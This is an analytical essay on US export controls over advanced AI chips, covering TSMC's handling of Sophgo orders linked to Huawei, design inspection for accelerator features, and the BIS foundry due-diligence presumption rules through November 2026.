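Heim's main criticism is that TSMC should not have supplied the chips to any company headquartered in China, because they were designed for AI. This is a stronger criticism than the more common one, that TSMC failed to spot Huawei's involvement. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so if its chip exceeded the US performance thresholds, TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo meant to keep every die for its own products. To comply, TSMC had to know how powerful the chip was, but it did not have to discover the link to Huawei.

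At the time, though, a foundry could generally take the customer's word for that. Moolenaar wrote that before 2025 Chinese companies could "simply lie" to chipmakers about their chips' specifications and end users. So Heim's criticism is decisive only if TSMC had reason to doubt what Sophgo said. What Sophgo told TSMC about the chip is not public.

Industry journalists disagreed about how much TSMC must have seen. In October 2024, heise's *Surprise* said it was clear that no front company could order chips from TSMC "without TSMC realizing what is being produced". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* said an intermediary could not pass off such a complex design as its own. By 2025, the same outlet was writing that TSMC cannot tell from a design who developed it or what it is for. These positions are partly compatible, because a foundry can hardly miss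 that it is making a very large and expensive processor, but the layout need not show whose engineers designed it.

TSMC's defence, given in its 2024 annual report, is that a foundry sees little of what happens downstream. TSMC also warns there that it can't fully ensure that no business partner, or third party set on evading the rules, diverts its chips. Jackson (2025) adds in *TSMC* that, by the company's account, the design information it receives does not identify a chip's designer or its destination. This defence is convincing for what happens after delivery, because a customer that lies about its plans can send the dies anywhere. But several warning signs in the Sophgo case arose before delivery, when TSMC was looking at the order, and its limited view downstream does not excuse missing those.

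TSMC would have learned rather little from ordinary paperwork. A search of the Entity List would not have found Sophgo until January 2025, and the company's stated business fitted the order. No public evidence links its technical leaders to Huawei, though such links may have existed, and BIS (2024) did not add a red flag for overlapping leadership until December 2024. Paperwork about packaging would have been the most useful. Moolenaar's letter indicates that the dies left TSMC unpackaged, so another company must have added the memory. If TSMC had asked which company would do the packaging and then confirmed it with that company, Sophgo would have needed a second accomplice or a convincing cover story.

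The order also had warning signs that TSMC could have noticed without analysing a circuit. Tom's Hardware argued that the die should probably have raised suspicion, because it had tens of billions of transistors and would have been expensive to develop, but came from an obscure firm. Multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process gives an upper limit on the transistor count, and BIS accepts this estimate as a first check. The red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors dates from October 2023, while the Sophgo work was under way. "Tens of billions" is too vague to show whether the die exceeded that threshold, and TSMC may not have known about the memory. Even so, a Chinese headquarters, a huge die and orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars were together reason enough to have an engineer look at the design.

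Examining the design was the only check that had much chance of exposing Huawei. In August 2022, before the Sophgo orders, BIS (2022) told foundries that a new customer's design is a red flag if it resembles one they have already received from a listed company. It advised them to consider comparing incoming layout files with their old ones. TSMC was well placed to do this because it had made the 910B's predecessor, the Ascend 910, before the cutoff.

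It is less certain whether the comparison would have worked. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs of the two dies that show many similarities but also significant differences, including fewer cores on the 910B. Software looking for an identical file would have missed the 910B, though a search for reused blocks might have caught it. BIS's red flag covered only designs from new customers, but BIS advised foundries to consider screening any design file they received.

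This makes a fairly good case that TSMC should have asked more questions, but a much weaker one that it knew about Huawei. Skipping a check that BIS had asked foundries to "consider" is not in itself wilful blindness. It would be different if an engineer had noticed the resemblance and a manager had told them to ignore it, but nothing public suggests that happened. BIS introduced its January 2025 rule partly in response to companies that had asked for more detailed guidance on due diligence. Under that rule's presumption, it matters much less whether a foundry notices a red flag.

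### Who bears the cost of suspicion

Vetting is bound to fall more heavily on small and new designers than on well-known ones such as Nvidia, even if the foundry asks everyone the same questions. A start-up is more likely to have a bare website, a founder with a foreign phone number and an order that looks too big for its staff. BIS's list of red flags also includes "little or no business background", which describes every new company.

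There is also a simple economic reason. Suppose an order is worth V, the foundry keeps a fraction m of that as profit, and vetting the customer costs a fixed amount c. Let p be the chance that the customer diverts the chips and BIS then fines the foundry the maximum, 2V. The order is worth taking only if

mV − 2pV − c > 0, or V > c / (m − 2p).

If the profit is 50 per cent and vetting costs $200,000, figures chosen only for illustration, a foundry with no suspicion should accept any order above $400,000. If p is 20 per cent, the minimum rises to $2 million, and at 25 per cent no order is large enough. So a foundry can accept a large customer at a level of suspicion that would rule out a small one. A real foundry would also consider future business, which helps promising start-ups, and the risk of losing access to American equipment, which hurts any buyer who looks doubtful.

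Caution about small customers would not necessarily have stopped Sophgo, which was big enough to be worth vetting and had a plausible business. If foundries respond to the case by distrusting small companies, they will turn away honest start-ups and may still accept the next large intermediary that looks legitimate.

Known designers have an advantage in law as well as in practice. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes how BIS responded to the risk of front companies by creating a list of vetted customers who could buy without a licence, while all others still needed one. A good track record is evidence, so treating an old customer more leniently isn't simply favouritism. But a new designer can't build a track record until a foundry agrees to make its chips.

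A customer can also lose its supplier long before anyone has proved wrongdoing. TSMC dropped PowerAIR, a Singaporean firm, in early 2025 after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia put the Singaporean company Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records. When the two US departments described the case in November 2026, they still referred to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Cutting off a suspicious buyer is sensible for the seller and may well be right, but the export rules offer no compensation to a buyer that turns out to be innocent.

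So far, the burden has fallen most clearly on chip designers in China. After the Sophgo affair, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Taiwan News. In November 2026, after BIS tightened its rules again, TSMC and Samsung reportedly told Chinese customers they would pause some processor shipments while applying for licences (DIGITIMES, *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that the new rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars, because foundries can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications. A Chinese company that designs television chips now has to wait while its foundry shows that the chips are not AI accelerators, because other companies lied and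 because it is headquartered in the same country.

There is much less evidence about small designers elsewhere. PowerAIR is a single case, and there is no public count of how many start-ups foundries have refused or delayed. The expectation that small designers fare worse is based on how the checks work and what they cost.

When a foundry screens new layouts against old ones, it uses plans that one customer entrusted to it to investigate another, and the first customer may never find out. No competitor sees the files, so the foundry has arguably kept its promise of secrecy. But customers handed over those plans so that the foundry could make their chips, and investigating other buyers is a second use.

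## Inspecting designs for AI accelerator features

Comparing a new layout with old ones can show who designed a chip. A foundry can also study the layout to work out what the chip does and whether it is an AI accelerator powerful enough to need a licence. The second check doesn't use other customers' files, but the foundry has to read the new customer's design more closely than manufacturing requires.

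When BIS (2023) asked the public for better ways to recognise such chips, it said a sign should be "knowable" to the foundry, or easy for it to determine, and "highly indicative" of a chip that the rules cover. Most of what a foundry can see meets one of these criteria but does poorly on the other.

### What the files and orders show

| Feature | How easily the foundry can see it | How strongly it points to an AI accelerator | Other chips that share it |
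|---|---|---|---|
| Process of 16/14 nanometres or below | Immediately | Very weakly | Phone, television and car chips |
| Very large die | Immediately | Moderately | Gaming graphics chips, network switches, server processors |
| Tens of thousands of multipliers in repeated blocks | With real effort | Strongly | Graphics chips, mobile-network radios, larger driver-assistance chips |
| Interface for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Fairly easily | Strongly | High-end routers, some supercomputer processors |
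| Fast links to other chips | Fairly easily | Moderately | Network switches, server processors |
| Advanced packaging | Easily, if the foundry does the packaging | Moderately | Server processors, some desktop and laptop processors |
| Large wafer order | Immediately | Weakly | Almost any successful product |

The process node is such weak evidence of a chip's purpose because, as Morales notes, the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are a decade old. Die size is better evidence because designers of AI chips often use most of the maximum area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. But Nvidia put the same 609-square-millimetre die into the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, a card for data centres, so inspecting the layout could not have shown which market a particular wafer was for.

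The arithmetic units are the best evidence of a chip's function, but they take the most work to find. Software can turn a layout back into a netlist, a list of the transistors and the wires between them. Designers routinely do this, using rules the foundry supplies, to check that a layout matches the intended circuit. Working out what an unfamiliar netlist computes is much harder, because the file may omit the designer's names for blocks and signals.

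Repeated blocks are one sign of an AI accelerator, which usually contains dozens of copies of a block of multipliers and local memory. But a bitcoin-mining chip also consists of hundreds of identical blocks, so an inspector has to look inside a block to tell the two chips apart. The mining blocks compute hashes by adding and shifting bits, and don't multiply. Looking inside the blocks doesn't work for programmable logic chips, which the BIS control entry lists alongside graphics and neural processors, because their buyers decide what the circuits do by loading a configuration after manufacture.

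An HBM interface is easier to spot. Each memory stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, so the die needs a dense field of tiny contacts along one edge. Few cheap products can justify the cost. The absence of this interface is much weaker evidence, because a chip can exceed the control threshold without HBM. The first chip from the American company Groq kept all its data in memory on the die, and still reached 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a 14-nanometre process. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, above the 4,800 threshold.

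A die can also reach memory through a neighbouring die. In *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), a response to the January 2025 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt all chips with fewer than ten billion transistors. It suggested that, if BIS was worried about such chips sharing a package with HBM, the exemption could be limited to chips with neither HBM nor an equivalent, such as a die-to-die connection. Links between separate chips also matter, because training a large model takes many accelerators working together. In 2023 BIS invited proposals for exempting accelerators with restricted links, giving the example of a set of up to 256 that could exchange data freely among themselves but send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second beyond the set.

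TSMC now treats HBM and advanced packaging as warning signs on any process. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, describes guidance that generally limits affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Even on those processes, their chips must not use HBM or need advanced packaging.

The size of an order is better evidence of scale than of function. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies as large as Nvidia's A100, or 640 phone chips of 100 square millimetres, so a thousand wafers could mean 60,000 accelerators or 640,000 phones. Very small orders are more informative. Designers often test a new chip on a multi-project wafer, where several customers split the cost and each typically gets a few hundred dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that these are too few to support AI applications, and suggested exempting runs of up to 600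 bare dies or ten wafers for each end user. Six hundred accelerators would be a small cluster by today's standards, but designers use prototype runs to find out whether a chip works, so an exemption would delay scrutiny until the customer had invested much more in the design.

Several of these features together can be close to conclusive. A die near the maximum size, with tens of thousands of multipliers, HBM contacts on two sides and fast links, is almost certainly an AI accelerator or a supercomputer processor. It is harder to tell whether its performance is above the legal threshold.

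### A worked example

Suppose a customer's chip performs 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Like other data-sheet figures, this one already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the chip's TPP is

320 × 16 = 5,120,

which is above the 4800 line. If the customer reports this honestly, the foundry has no need to inspect anything.

Suppose the customer gives the speed as 290 trillion operations per second and describes the product as a graphics chip for gamers. The stated TPP is 290 × 16 = 4,640. If both statements were true, the exemption for chips not meant for data centres would apply.

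The foundry extracts the netlist and finds 125 identical blocks, each with 1,024 multiply-accumulate units, for a total of 128,000. Each unit performs two operations per clock cycle. At 1.25 billion cycles per second (1.25 gigahertz), the chip performs

2 × 128,000 × 1.25 billion = 320 trillion operations per second.

At 1.13 gigahertz, the same circuits perform about 290 trillion operations per second. The layout does not show the clock speed, so it is consistent with both the true figure and the false one. Any speed below about 1.17 gigahertz, only 6 per cent less than the real one, puts the chip under the threshold. The foundry could estimate the speed from what it knows about its own transistors, but voltage and cooling can easily change the result by more than 6 per cent.

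A bigger lie would be easier to catch. If the customer had claimed a speed of 100 trillion operations per second, the clock would have to run at 0.39 gigahertz, and nobody pays for 128,000 multipliers on an advanced process to run them that slowly.

The customer could also plan to switch some of the blocks off. With 117 of the 125 active at full speed, the TPP is 4,792, just below the threshold. Switching blocks off is normal practice, because large dies often have defects and designers include spare blocks. Nvidia's A100 die has 128 main processing blocks, but the product uses only 108. The layout shows all the blocks, but the designer decides after testing how many to enable in the finished chip, and the foundry may not know whether a later owner could turn the others back on.

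Combining dies in one package can defeat the check altogether. A die with 32,000 of the same units has a TPP of 1,280 at 1.25 gigahertz, which is below the lowest threshold in the control entry. Four of these dies in one package have a combined TPP of 5,120, but a foundry that delivers unpackaged wafers sees only the small die. In its 2023 guidance on counting transistors, BIS told foundries to combine the counts for dies they make if they know the dies will share a package, but did not require them to include dies made elsewhere.

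Even the number of bits takes some interpretation. Many AI chips use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores a number's sign in 1 bit, its scale in 8 and its significant digits in 7. The format also assumes a leading 1 that it doesn't store, so a bfloat16 unit contains an 8-bit multiplier, like a unit for 8-bit whole numbers. An inspector who overlooked the surrounding circuits would mistake one for the other and calculate a TPP of 2,560 for a chip whose correct TPP is 5,120.

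The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that designers routinely include "dummy" transistors in their layouts, which do nothing except help the factory etch and polish the wafer evenly. A simple transistor count includes them, while a netlist shows that they play no part in the logic.

Inspection is therefore better at showing that a chip complies with the rules than at proving that a borderline one breaks them. The chip in Tesla's 2019 self-driving computer has two large arrays with a total of 18,432 multiply-accumulate units, which work on 8-bit numbers at 2 gigahertz. An engineer would probably recognize the arrays as part of an AI accelerator, but even at twice the clock speed Tesla intended, they would give the chip a TPP of only about 1,180. A foundry could clear this die without relying on what the customer said about its speed, though it would still have to ask how many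 dies would go into a package.

### TSMC's checks before November 2026

According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, TSMC could previously check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain designs from Chinese customers to determine whether they fell outside US controls. Since the rule of 19 November 2026, it can no longer rely on that process for the customers concerned, and their advanced chips need an export licence unless an exception applies.

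The report doesn't describe how TSMC did the checking, so it doesn't establish that TSMC was counting multipliers in its customers' files. TSMC's engineers may have read layouts, compared data sheets with what they knew of the design, or done something simpler. The January 2025 rule let a foundry clear some chips by their transistor count, and "computing power" may be a loose description of that.

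Even so, the report makes it harder to argue that foundries can't judge a design at all. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips. If the chips had passed a performance check, TSMC was making fairly fine distinctions between AI chips that were legal to ship and those that weren't. The worked example suggests that inspection is least reliable for such distinctions.

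The new rule also changes the incentive to inspect designs. When a favourable result could save an order, a Chinese designer had reason to show TSMC more of its design, and TSMC had reason to study it. Now the designer needs a licence even if its chip would have passed. Chinese customers' designs may be more private at the foundry as a result, but only because their orders have stopped.

### The confidentiality objection

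A customer can't reasonably object to the foundry opening its layout file. The foundry's software already has to process every shape in the design to manufacture the chip, and its engineers may study particular circuits when a chip comes out faulty. Inspecting for AI accelerator features is new because the foundry would read the layout to find out what the chip is for, and then act on what it finds.

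Inspecting a layout to work out what the chip is for gives the foundry knowledge it didn't have before. The layout's billions of polygons mean little at a glance, but a note that an unannounced chip has 128,000 multipliers and room for six memory stacks is easy to remember and valuable to a competitor. The foundry may also use what it learns against the customer, by refusing the order or reporting it to a government. The objection is therefore that a customer who agreed to have its layout processed did not agree to have it interpreted or used to its disadvantage.

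In the January 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that a foundry's agreements with its customers could prohibit it from analysing confidential material such as a design file. It also thought performance was hard to judge from such a file. BIS therefore preferred measures that require less inspection of the design, such as the manufacturing process, which the foundry already knows, and the number of transistors, which it can confirm with the packaging company. This was a real concession to confidentiality, although BIS presented it mainly as a way to get more reliable answers.

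BIS tells exporters not to blind themselves to unwelcome facts, but a contract that forbids a foundry from analyzing a customer's design could have that effect. The contract doesn't resolve a red flag. A foundry that sees one can ask the customer for permission to inspect the design, and refuse the order if the customer says no.

The objection is also weaker for new orders than for old ones, because foundries can put a right of inspection in their terms, so that designers know about it before sending anything. Their consent would still not be entirely free, since few designers can easily leave TSMC. The industry also already tolerates some reading of designs for purposes other than manufacture. Companies that license ready-made circuit blocks often embed identifying tags in the layout, and foundries can read these to track products on which royalties are due. However, reading a tag reveals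 much less than searching for every multiplier, and the tag's owner put it there for others to find.

### Limiting who learns what

Software could do much of the inspection while revealing little about the design to the foundry's staff. It would extract the netlist, look for known kinds of multiplier, count them and assume a high clock speed. It would then report only whether the resulting TPP could exceed the threshold. Tesla's chip would pass without anyone needing to see the multiplier count.

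A person would need to review the designs that fail, which are likely to be the most ambitious ones, whose owners have the most to lose from a leak. A designer who knows how the software recognises a multiplier can also try to build one that it misses. The foundry therefore has a reason to keep its methods secret, but honest customers have an equally good reason to ask what the software looks for.

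A foundry could give the difficult cases to compliance staff who have no contact with sales teams or with engineers working for rival customers. This would protect a designer from the most likely kind of leak, but a small group would learn the main features of many unreleased AI chips, which would make its members attractive to spies and recruiters. The separation also wouldn't shield the foundry from liability for what these employees learned, and they would still work for a company that loses money whenever they stop an order.

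An independent laboratory would not have that last problem. It could also run a finished sample to measure what a layout can't show, such as the chip's speed and how many of its units work. The US government already uses outside testing for some exports of finished chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists testing by a US third party among the conditions for case-by-case review of certain sales to China. Under that January 2026 policy, BIS considers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

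That precedent fits foundries imperfectly. The H200 is a commercial product with published specifications, while a foundry's customer may be a year from announcing its chip. Testing also has to wait until the foundry has made expensive masks and produced some chips. The best time to test would probably be after a prototype run and before the main order, when there are working samples but too few for the customer to have diverted many. For a chip made of several dies, the laboratory would need the whole package, since testing only one die would repeat the foundry's mistake.

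Designers would also want to know what else the laboratory does. TechInsights offers chip-level analysis to companies worried about export controls through its *Compliance and Supply Chain Monitor*, so the skills are commercially available. On the same page, it promises customers knowledge of the technology landscape "ahead of your competitors". A designer could sensibly trust such a firm with unreleased samples only if there were strict limits on how it used them.

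Government inspectors wouldn't compete with the designer, and could compare a design with intelligence that no foundry or laboratory has. But the designer would be revealing its plans to a state. A designer in California might prefer that to trusting another company. One in Shenzhen certainly wouldn't if the inspectors were American, and a European firm might worry that its plans would reach American competitors. Having a government that the designer trusts inspect the design and send only the result to Washington would reduce the problem, provided that BIS accepted the result.

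### Proposals that leave the layout alone

Research on verifying chip controls has concentrated on other points in the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be ready in about a year. BIS, exporters or accredited outside auditors would check whether chips remain in authorised places, whether the organisations acquiring or using them are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the computing power for prohibited purposes. None of these checks requires a foundry to interpret a customer's circuits, and the buyer, rather than the designer, would have to disclose most of the information.

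Export controls rely on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips or renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls provide none of these abilities, and that mechanisms built into the chips are necessary to supply them. These mechanisms would give information about a chip's operation to whoever had the authority to check it, and the foundry would only have to manufacture them.

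These approaches work best when an honest designer's product later falls into the wrong hands. They offer much less protection against a designer who lies to the foundry from the start. That designer won't voluntarily add a monitoring feature, and BIS won't know to track a chip that it believes is a harmless video processor. Somebody still has to establish what such a chip is before it leaves the more visible part of the supply chain.

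*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an older idea, monitoring the factory, as a way for countries to detect secret production of advanced AI chips under a treaty. Inspectors would watch a plant's purchases for undeclared manufacturing materials and verify its "design information", meaning the design of the building, to find hidden rooms. They would learn about the plant and how much it could produce, but not about any customer's circuits, so designers' secrets would be well protected. But a modern foundry makes phone processors and AI accelerators with the same machines and much the same materials. To find out how many wafers were for AI, inspectors would have to rely on the foundry's own description of its orders or look at the chip designs.

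## Presuming that a chip is controlled

BIS's main answer to this problem is a rule, in force since 31 January 2025, that a foundry must treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip until it has one of three kinds of evidence to the contrary. The foundry doesn't have to understand the chip, and it can take the designer's word only if the designer has a status that BIS recognises.

BIS presented this foundry due diligence rule as a response to "requests from the public" for more procedures. Companies commenting on its earlier chip controls had often asked how to confirm that a chip fell below the performance thresholds, and BIS promised them "objective, bright-line rules". But asking how to check a chip isn't the same as asking for a presumption that it is controlled. BIS also had its own reasons. Its red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors didn't help foundries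 assess chips with fewer, some of which BIS had concluded could exceed the thresholds. It had also seen "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

### What the foundry must presume

The rule covers any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A phone processor and an AI accelerator are therefore both initially presumed to be controlled.

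A foundry or packaging house that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip meets the definition in 3A090.a and is "designed or marketed for datacenters". The second presumption stops a customer from clearing a fairly powerful chip by calling it a gaming product.

Only foundries and packaging houses have to presume that a chip is controlled. Once the designer has its chips, it can classify them by their actual performance, and so can anyone who buys them. A chip can therefore be presumed controlled when it leaves the factory and be classified as an ordinary phone part afterward.

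A foundry that can't overcome the presumption must follow every licence requirement for 3A090.a. In January 2025 those rules formally required a licence for every country, as the law firm WSGR explained. BIS nevertheless expected only about 375 extra licence applications a year. Most of the foundries' revenue came from designers in Taiwan and countries friendly to the United States, and BIS had given those designers an easy way to overcome the presumption.

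### When the designer's word is enough

A foundry can accept a data sheet, or another statement of the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, from an approved or authorized designer. If the figures are below the thresholds in 3A090.a, the foundry can treat the chip as uncontrolled.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and named. The original list has 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Tesla. Twenty-six are American, counting BAE Systems' US arm, and the other seven are from Taiwan, Japan and Europe. The list also includes Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin-mining chips. Sophgo's affiliate designed the same kind of chip, so BIS was judging companies more than products.

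To join the list, a designer must tell BIS who owns it and disclose any ties to governments or armed forces. It must also list the advanced chips it expects to design, with their technical specifications and intended uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of several US agencies then considers the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion and the export controls of its home country. When the committee chose the first companies for the list, it also considered whether each had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, which no start-up has.

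A company can't be approved if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reasons that such companies may face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information in order to get restricted chips made. This reasoning is about the companies' situation, and BIS applies it to honest ones as well.

Designers are authorized without being vetted, but they must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and export control partners. They can't be located in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent there. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

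BIS meant this status to be temporary for companies that didn't seek approval. Under the original rule, a designer would have needed to apply for approved status to remain authorized after 13 April 2026. That month BIS moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. After that date, authorized status lasts for 180 days from the application. A designer that applies on 1 January 2027 will lose the status on 30 June if BIS hasn't approved it by then, even if BIS alone caused the delay.

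### Counting transistors

A designer with neither status can still clear its chip if a more trusted company, either the foundry or an approved packaging house, counts the transistors. To do the count, the foundry must package the chip itself, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries. BIS named 24 approved packaging houses, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the American specialist Amkor.

Either company must attest that the finished package is below a limit:

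- 30 billion transistors, whether or not the package contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM); or
- without HBM, 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

The January 2025 text omits 2028. BIS presumably meant the limit of 35 billion to continue through that year, but under the literal text a chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029. In another paragraph of the same note, as first published, BIS told foundries to presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled, which is the reverse of its explanation elsewhere in the rule.

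The transistor count can be an upper estimate. The foundry multiplies the area of each advanced logic die in the package by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds up the results. The total excludes memory stacks and any logic dies made on older processes.

Take a 600-square-millimetre die, made on a process that can fit 90 million transistors into each square millimetre:

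600 × 90 million = 54 billion.

This is above every limit, including the one for 2029. The foundry can then use standard verification software to estimate the number of transistors from the layout file, which BIS allows for "edge cases". This second estimate will probably be lower, because no real chip is packed to maximum density throughout. Nvidia's A100, made on a process of about this density, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or around 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, the 600-square-millimetre die would have 39 billion transistors. It would still fail today, but would narrowly pass from 2029 if it had no HBM.

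A die that fails the count could be something other than an AI accelerator, such as a network switch. But the foundry must now get a statement from an approved or authorized designer, or ask BIS for a licence.

A phone processor is much smaller, but is usually made on a newer process. With an area of 100 square millimetres and a density of 200 million transistors per square millimetre, it has

100 × 200 million = 20 billion.

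This figure is realistic: Apple reports 19 billion transistors for its 2023 phone processor, the A17 Pro. The chip is well under the limit, and the foundry can establish that from the area and the process alone, without opening the layout file. If the designer put two of these dies in one package, the total would be 40 billion, which is over the limit.

The test also tightens as manufacturing improves. A die of up to 333 square millimetres can pass on the older process, but the maximum is 150 on the newer one. Raising the limits in 2027 and 2029 partly offsets this, but only for chips without HBM.

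### What a transistor count can miss

BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of most small chips, since most aren't accelerators, but it is less reassuring when a designer is trying to get an accelerator past the test.

Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of around 15,800. If a designer could shrink it while keeping the same ratio of performance to transistors, the smaller chip would reach the 4800 threshold with

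80 billion × 4,800 / 15,800 ≈ 24 billion transistors,

which is comfortably below the limit. A real chip wouldn't shrink so neatly, because some circuits take up space whatever its size. But the chip from Groq that exceeds the TPP threshold without using HBM has only about 27 billion transistors, on a process from the middle of the last decade. A foundry that relied on the count could clear it.

A controlled chip remains controlled even if it passes the count, and a foundry that has other grounds for suspicion still has to investigate. BIS also requires foundries to keep checking approved and authorized designers. The presumption therefore saves the foundry from the difficult task of assessing a chip's performance, but the foundry must still judge whether the customer is honest, as before.

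### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for almost all of the US chip industry by revenue, sent BIS its comments in March 2025. It accepted that export controls were necessary, but objected that the presumption caught too much harmless business.

The association's largest request was the exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it argued were "unlikely to be used in AI training". But at the H200's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with ten billion transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a performance density of about 19, enough to meet the second condition in 3A090.a. BIS therefore had good reason to hesitate, even though the exemption would have spared many ordinary chips.

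The Semiconductor Industry Association had a stronger objection to the order of the steps. If a designer is neither approved nor authorized and uses an outside packaging house, the foundry must have the packaging house's attestation before it ships the wafers there. At that point the packaging house hasn't made the package, so it has to rely on the production plan and on technical details from the foundry that wants its attestation. The association called an accurate attestation at this stage "impossible".

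An attestation based on a plan still has some value. In the Sophgo case, it would have required the customer to give a named packaging house a plan that the house was willing to sign, instead of making unchecked claims to TSMC. But a customer can change its plan once the wafers have arrived. The association suggested dropping the requirement for shipments from a foundry to an approved packaging house. This would weaken the controls less than it seems, because the packaging house must overcome the same presumption before it ships the finished chips, and by then it can count what is in the package.

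The association also raised several cases that BIS seemed not to have thought about. Foundries make test chips to check their processes, and sometimes send them out for packaging and get them back. The association wanted these chips exempted, since no customer receives them. It pointed out that some companies on the packaging list might only test chips, and that a company that doesn't assemble the package can't confirm what is inside. It also asked BIS to exclude dummy transistors, and said it had found no guidance on them in the rule. BIS's instructions for counting transistors from a layout mention "both active and passive" ones, which may be meant to include dummies, but the rule doesn't define either word.

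The association also asked whether a company's approval covers its subsidiaries. It wanted wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies to share their parent's status wherever they are located, arguing that the parent is responsible for them anyway.

BIS has adopted few, if any, of the association's requests. Its April 2026 rule changed only the deadline for authorized designers. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS mentioned none of the requests and announced that it was making the presumption harder to overcome.

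### Moolenaar's question

For a time it was unclear how much the presumption mattered. The worldwide licence requirement behind it came from another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS said it would not enforce that rule. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure which parts of it were still valid. Foundries had a related problem, because presuming that a chip is controlled has little effect if the shipment would need no licence even for a controlled chip.

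In the August 2026 letter that put a value on Sophgo's wafers, Representative John Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to confirm that the foundries' duty still applied. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* described this as a call to enforce a "Biden-era export control" and quoted the aim of ensuring that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers".

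There was already some evidence that the duty applied. BIS had amended the note containing the presumption only four months before to extend a deadline, and an agency has little reason to do that for a rule it has abandoned. But Moolenaar's worry was reasonable, because a rule can remain in the regulations without anyone enforcing it, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for a year and a half.

In its November 2026 rule, BIS formally withdrew the worldwide licence requirement but kept the presumption that a chip is controlled, and made it stricter for some designers.

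### The November 2026 rule

Most of the November rule is about data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. In its press release of 15 November, BIS (2026) didn't mention foundries, and stated that the rule had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule was in force four days later. BIS is taking comments until January 2027, but the foundries had to comply in the meantime, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already in transit.

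The change for foundries affects designers located in countries to which controlled AI chips can't go without a licence, and designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in such a country. These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia, and the five that BIS added: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. For these designers, only the statement of an approved or authorized designer now overcomes the presumption. As the South Korean journalist 이 explains, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging house no longer does.

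That remaining option is much less useful than it sounds. Companies with a Chinese parent can't have either status. The five added countries are outside the groups whose companies can be authorized, so a designer headquartered in one of them has to seek full approval. No company from any of the five was on the original list.

The effect is clearest for the phone processor with 20 billion transistors. In each case below, TSMC makes the chip and packages it in Taiwan.

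| Designer | What could clear the chip before 19 November 2026 | What can clear it now |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | Its own data sheet or TSMC's count | The same |
| A German-owned start-up in Munich | TSMC's count, or its own data sheet if it is an authorized designer | The same |
| A Singaporean-owned start-up in Singapore | TSMC's count | Its own data sheet, but only if BIS approves it as a designer |
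| A phone company with headquarters in Beijing | TSMC's count | Nothing |

For the company in Beijing, TSMC can still multiply 100 by 200 million and get 20 billion, but the result no longer has any legal effect. TSMC must presume that the phone chip is an AI chip for data centres, whether or not anyone at TSMC or BIS believes it is one. Since a controlled AI chip for a company with headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it is going, the phone chip needs one too.

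For the start-up in Singapore, whether a licence is needed depends more on the destination. Controlled chips need a licence to enter Singapore, so a delivery to the company's own office would require one.

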